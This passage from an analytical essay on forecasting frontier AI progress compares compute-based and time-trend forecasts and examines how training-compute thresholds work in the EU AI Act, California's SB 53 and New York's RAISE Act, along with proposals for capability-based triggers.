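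The first and last rows have the same rate of algorithmic progress, but scale accounts for most of the improvement in the first and methods for most of it in the last. Mertens and colleagues and Kaplan could therefore both be right about the models they describe. The table can't show that they are, because its rates are assumptions, not measurements.

The period studied matters because growth in frontier compute later slowed. Mertens and colleagues' data end with GPT-4.5, the largest model in their sample, and OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require a company's computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would still require nearly fivefold growth a year.

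Mertens and colleagues warned that frontier progress might slow significantly if compute growth slowed, but the best ECI score has so far kept rising at about 14 points a year since GPT-4.5. Their regression describes how companies improved their models up to early 2025, and it did not predict well what happened when the companies changed their approach.

The results also depend on whether reasoning models are included. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they put the ten back, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The date effects are 0.70 for the middle period and 0.69 for the last, so the regression shows no shared progress among non-reasoning models after about the middle of 2024. Yet the ECI was rising faster than before at that time.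 Developers may have been putting their best new ideas into reasoning models, which the regression leaves out.

The choice of benchmark has a smaller effect. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, shared progress amounted to a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, but compute still accounted for 73% of the best model's performance.

The two sides also define progress differently. The regression averages shared progress over hundreds of models, many of them small and open, and treats each company's advantage as constant over time. If one company improves its methods faster than the field, the extra improvement ends up in the model effects. Kaplan describes the methods of a single leading company, including unpublished ones.

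The ECI allows a rough check on Kaplan's claim without exact figures for Anthropic's compute. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, whose average slope therefore implies a gain of about 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in early 2025 and Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in 2026, a gain of 37 points. If Opus 5.5 used a hundred times as much compute, which is probably generous, the increase would explain about 18 of those points, or 22 with the steepest of the three Llama slopes. A tenfold increase would explain 9 to 11.

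So factors other than training compute probably produced at least 15 of the 37 points, and quite possibly most of them. This supports Kaplan, although those factors include longer reasoning at the time of answering. The slope was also estimated from older open models, and newer methods may gain more from each tenfold increase in training compute.

### Compute spent on finding better methods

A training run's FLOP count leaves out the compute used in the experiments that led to its recipe. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, but he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These views are consistent if companies use much of their computing power to look for better algorithms.

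Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works this out with a formula by Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour includes work done by AI systems. If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.1. If the company also quadruples its research compute, so that it can test all the extra ideas, progress speeds up fourfold.

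METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed 80% of this acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues in response that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

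Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if Tadepalli is right, forecasters can't assume that the rate of algorithmic progress will stay constant. It would slow down if companies had less compute for experiments, even if their final training runs stayed the same size. It could also speed up without larger training runs, as McCandlish expects it to as AI systems take over more of the research.

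## Should forecasts and laws rely on training compute?

Forecasters can predict what next year's best model will be able to do by extrapolating from training compute or from the trend over time alone. Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute, setting thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP at which special duties begin. Changes in training efficiency cause problems for both groups, but lawmakers are slower to adjust because they have to amend a statute, whereas forecasters can quickly refit a curve.

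### Release date against compute

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested the two approaches on the same data in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They took 38 models from a public leaderboard and predicted their scores on six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. One method used a sigmoid to predict the score directly from compute or release date. The others first used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then converted that measure into a score. The measure was either PC-1, the first of the capability factors that Ruan and colleagues extracted from benchmark scores, or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

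They also adjusted for over-training by replacing each model's compute with the amount a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss under the Hoffmann formula.

To imitate real forecasting, they split the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They scored only the predictions for frontier models, the ones that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. These are the typical errors, as root mean squares in percentage points:

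| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| By way of Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| By way of PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better on two of the three routes and slightly worse on the third. The evidence is limited because there are few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months.

Release date is a good predictor only for frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models, the error was 14.6 points using release date and 10.2 using compute. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so release date is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano came out on the same day, but Epoch AI puts them ten points apart on the ECI.

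Pimpale and colleagues based their real forecasts on release date and Elo because developers no longer publish the compute of most frontier models. In early 2025 they predicted how well AI agents would do in January 2026, with one forecast for agents using a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and another for agents using the best public scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffold |
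|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts score 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

By that January, the best score a major developer had reported on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high. The forecast for simple scaffolds was much too low. The benchmark's maintainers ran the same model with a minimal scaffold and got about 74%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they fitted their curves mostly to models from before the shift to reasoning.

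They also expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April. This is a good result for a method that uses no information about model training.

### Why time trends work, and when they break

The date predicts a model's scores only because several things that affect scores have grown at steady rates: spending, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the efficiency of training methods. If capability rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in effective compute, and compute and efficiency each grow by a constant factor every year, then capability rises in a straight line over time.

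In an invented example, an index gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Training compute has been growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold and the index gains 10.8 points a year. One forecaster plots the index against date and fits a line, while another plots it against training compute alone and so attributes the whole gain to compute, at 17.9 points for each tenfold increase.

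| What happens next | True gain per year | Forecast from date | Forecast from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Compute growth slows to twofold, efficiency grows as before | 7.8 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Compute growth slows to twofold, efficiency growth slows in proportion | 5.4 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Efficiency growth speeds up to ninefold, compute grows as before | 15.6 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

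As long as training compute keeps growing at the same rate, forecasts based on the date and forecasts based on compute agree, so no amount of past data can show which is better. If that growth slows, the forecast based on the date will be too high. The forecast based on compute will be right if improvements in methods depend entirely on compute, and too low to the extent that they don't.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

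METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

Their first assumption is that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C times an efficiency multiplier A:

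Y = F(AC).

The second is a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. Here E is the compute that a company uses for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

A positive β means improvements get harder to find as methods get better, and λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

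If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at the rate

γ(1 + λ/β)g,

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from one percent more training compute with the same methods. Compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates in the past, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. This is the third row of the table above.

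Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, doubling training compute alone multiplies the time horizon by about 1.4. Doubling both training and experimental compute multiplies it by about 1.85, once the extra experiments have produced better methods.

They checked one prediction of the model, that time horizon should follow a power law in compute when methods don't change. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for over-training. But the researchers don't regard the test as decisive. It covers only two families, they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the curve flattens somewhat at the top.

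For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as The Information had reported them, and assumed that the growth rate for 2029–2030 would continue afterwards. Compute growth stays close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. The delays are relative to a simple continuation of the trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
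| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more doublings remain when it begins. If the time horizon is 12 hours when its doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen, reaching one month of work (about 167 hours) takes 3.8 doublings, or 53 months instead of 27. Reaching a year of work (about 2,000 hours) takes 7.4 doublings, so it happens more than four years later than it would have without the slowdown.

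The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is weak evidence that γ falls. In the last row, which allows for this fall, the first milestone comes five years later.

The most doubtful assumption is that only compute limits research. Including human researchers in the calculation makes little difference. If their number keeps growing by 60% a year, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could matter much more. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a runaway in which AI systems keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR credits AI itself with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up and observed no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how much of a bottleneck compute is.

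It isn't clear when a slowdown would start. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of it, which can't go on for long. A company that starts with 10% of the world's AI compute and grows fourfold a year, while the total grows 2.5-fold, would have 41% after three years and would need more than the world total after five. Epoch AI expects growth at the top companies could become tied to total chip production within a few years.

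METR's measure may be too imprecise to show a slowdown by the time one comes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which left little to set an upper limit on its estimated ability. The top of the interval is 13 times the bottom. That is nearly four doublings, or more than two years of progress on the old trend.

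### A speed-up that neither axis would have predicted

The fourth row of the invented table resembles what happened in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record ECI score over time, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

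The speed-up looks real, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the bend is March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the records, the bent line fit better than the straight one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters. Epoch AI did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, which might fit equally well. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, around October 2024.

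Extending the earlier trend line would have put the record about 12 points too low by the end of 2025. A forecast based on training compute would have been no more accurate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about three times as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored 24 points higher on the ECI. Ho and colleagues' scale implies a gain of roughly nine points per tenfold increase in compute, so the extra compute explains only four or five of those 24 points.

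In September 2026, Epoch AI described the same change as two trends. Record scores among models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Record scores among reasoning models have risen by 14 points a year, starting almost 5 points higher. On this reading, a faster trend among reasoning models replaced the old one, which never sped up. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had to foresee the invention of reasoning models, and could not have done so by extrapolating the old trend, whatever variable it was plotted against.

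The reasoning trend also gives a forecast of a record ECI score of 169.9 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.4. The data behind this forecast end with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June. No later model had beaten that score by the end of August, when the trend line had reached 165, but the gap is within the normal scatter. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI in November, so a fair check of the forecast should use the old version of the index.

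Release dates also miss models that companies keep internal. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress in 2026 continued at its old rate, apart from one jump at Mythos, but that the acceleration is clear once Anthropic's internal models are included. A forecaster who wants to track internal models needs to know when their training finished, which companies usually keep secret.

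A time trend is therefore the better default for forecasting what frontier models can do, since release dates are public and the trend includes every source of progress. Forecasters need compute to estimate what would happen if chip supply, spending or a law changed how fast compute grows.

### Thresholds in three laws

A law can't use a time trend, because it has to specify which models or companies it covers. Three laws use training compute to define their coverage.

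| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; companies with revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
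| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more than its status as a presumption suggests, because the Act's other criteria are vague and regulators with few staff need a clear cutoff to decide where to look.

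The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The order also covered data centres capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A centre at that threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed, would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The laws count compute used for more than pretraining. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the introductory text of the EU Act also lists synthetic data generation. This partly addresses Caputo's worry that reasoning models would fall below a threshold meant for pretraining, but the laws don't count inference compute.

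### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of these thresholds. Compute tends to rise with a model's capability, and so with its potential for harm. Developers can calculate it cheaply, and they know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Outsiders can partly check it, because large runs need large numbers of chips. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to identify models for closer examination, but don't think it should determine which safeguards a model needs.

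Capability tests can't give that advance notice because they need a model to run on. The EU Act takes advantage of the early notice compute gives by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way. Caputo adds that a high threshold keeps the burden on a few rich companies and away from small developers and users.

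Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models keep outperforming larger ones, so a fixed threshold soon stops corresponding to a particular level of risk. She prefers thresholds that change over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

Epoch AI's estimates support her on capability:

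| Model | Released | Training compute | ECI | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 | No | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | Probably not |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 | No | No |

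The American threshold covers Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The European threshold covers Llama 3.1-405B but not Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 17 points higher. The ECI measures general ability, not danger, but these thresholds are a poor fit for a law aimed at the most capable models.

Heim and Koessler's argument holds up against some of these objections. It is acceptable for a filter to catch harmless models, because the closer examination will clear them. The filter fails when dangerous models fall below the threshold, and this becomes more likely every year. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order would have taken less than 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below the European threshold too.

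### When frontier models fall below 10²⁶

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes this predicted problem a current one for California and New York. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it didn't limit its own pace.

Under SB 53, a company that trains one model above the compute threshold counts as a frontier developer, and it must publish a safety framework if its revenue is large enough. But transparency and incident reports are required only for frontier models, so a company like Anthropic can be a frontier developer and still not have to file them for a very capable model below the threshold. IT之家 reports that McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder, said an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face fell outside the rules because of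 the compute threshold.

When Anthropic backed SB 53, it called the law's training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has asked for 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks its efficient training puts more of its models between the two. Companies rarely ask for rules that they expect to burden them more than their competitors, so the request is more credible as a view about risk. However, Anthropic also has a stake in what a federal law would say.

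Lowering a compute threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of efficiency gains if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 25 months if it improves threefold. A lower threshold is also harder for outsiders to police. Josh You's estimate for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP implies that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 20,000 chips for three months, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP only about 2,000, which far more companies have.

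Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) addresses the second problem by adding a test of company size. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small company with a dangerous model would therefore be exempt, as would a large company that kept every training run below 10²⁵ FLOP. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

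In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would base regulation on the company alone. They argue that any trigger based on a model's characteristics quickly goes out of date, and that even a regulator with the power to update it may struggle to do so. Much of a system's capability now comes from the software around the model and from inference compute. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their products also change faster than statutes.

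In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress depends on all the compute a company uses for research, including its experiments. A rule based on total research spending would count nearly all of that compute, while a limit on single training runs counts only part of it. Such a rule is weakest where capable models need little compute. Kimi K2 Thinking needed less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, and a company that reproduces frontier capabilities a year late may never be large enough for the rule to cover.

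### What a capability trigger would need

Laws could instead set thresholds based on capability itself. Anthropic writes in its framework that such thresholds may make sense over time, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. The framework already includes a relative version, under which a developer would have to publish new documentation whenever it releases a model that is materially more capable than any of its earlier ones in one of four risk areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Because this rule compares a developer's models with each other, it doesn't require an absolute scale of capability.

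An absolute capability threshold needs a benchmark, and a model's score on it depends heavily on the tester. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public scaffold. A law that set the threshold at 50% would have covered the model or not depending on which scaffold the tester used. The law would therefore have to specify how much effort testers must make, including how many tokens the model may use. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that longer tasks need larger token budgets, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first and can understate what a model can do.

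Legislators would also have to decide how the law should handle uncertainty. If the limit were a time horizon of 24 hours, METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would put the model below it, but the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the true value could be above the limit. A cautious rule would use the top of the interval, which would give developers a reason to help make the measurement more precise, whereas a lenient rule that used the bottom would reward imprecision.

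Someone also has to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal and finds that most of the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessing bodies it depends on don't exist yet. Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent evaluation exists. Its framework would have developers test their own models at first and hire at least one outside evaluator within six months of the law passing.

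Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would give such tests a larger role. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry them out. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. The authorities could also block the training or release of a model whose capabilities passed set limits without matching safeguards.

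To block a release, regulators must test a finished model, which is hard but possible. To stop a training run partway, they must test an unfinished model, before the post-training that may bring out most of its abilities. When a company asks for permission to start training, there is no model to test, so regulators can examine only the company's safeguards, its earlier models and the compute it plans to use.
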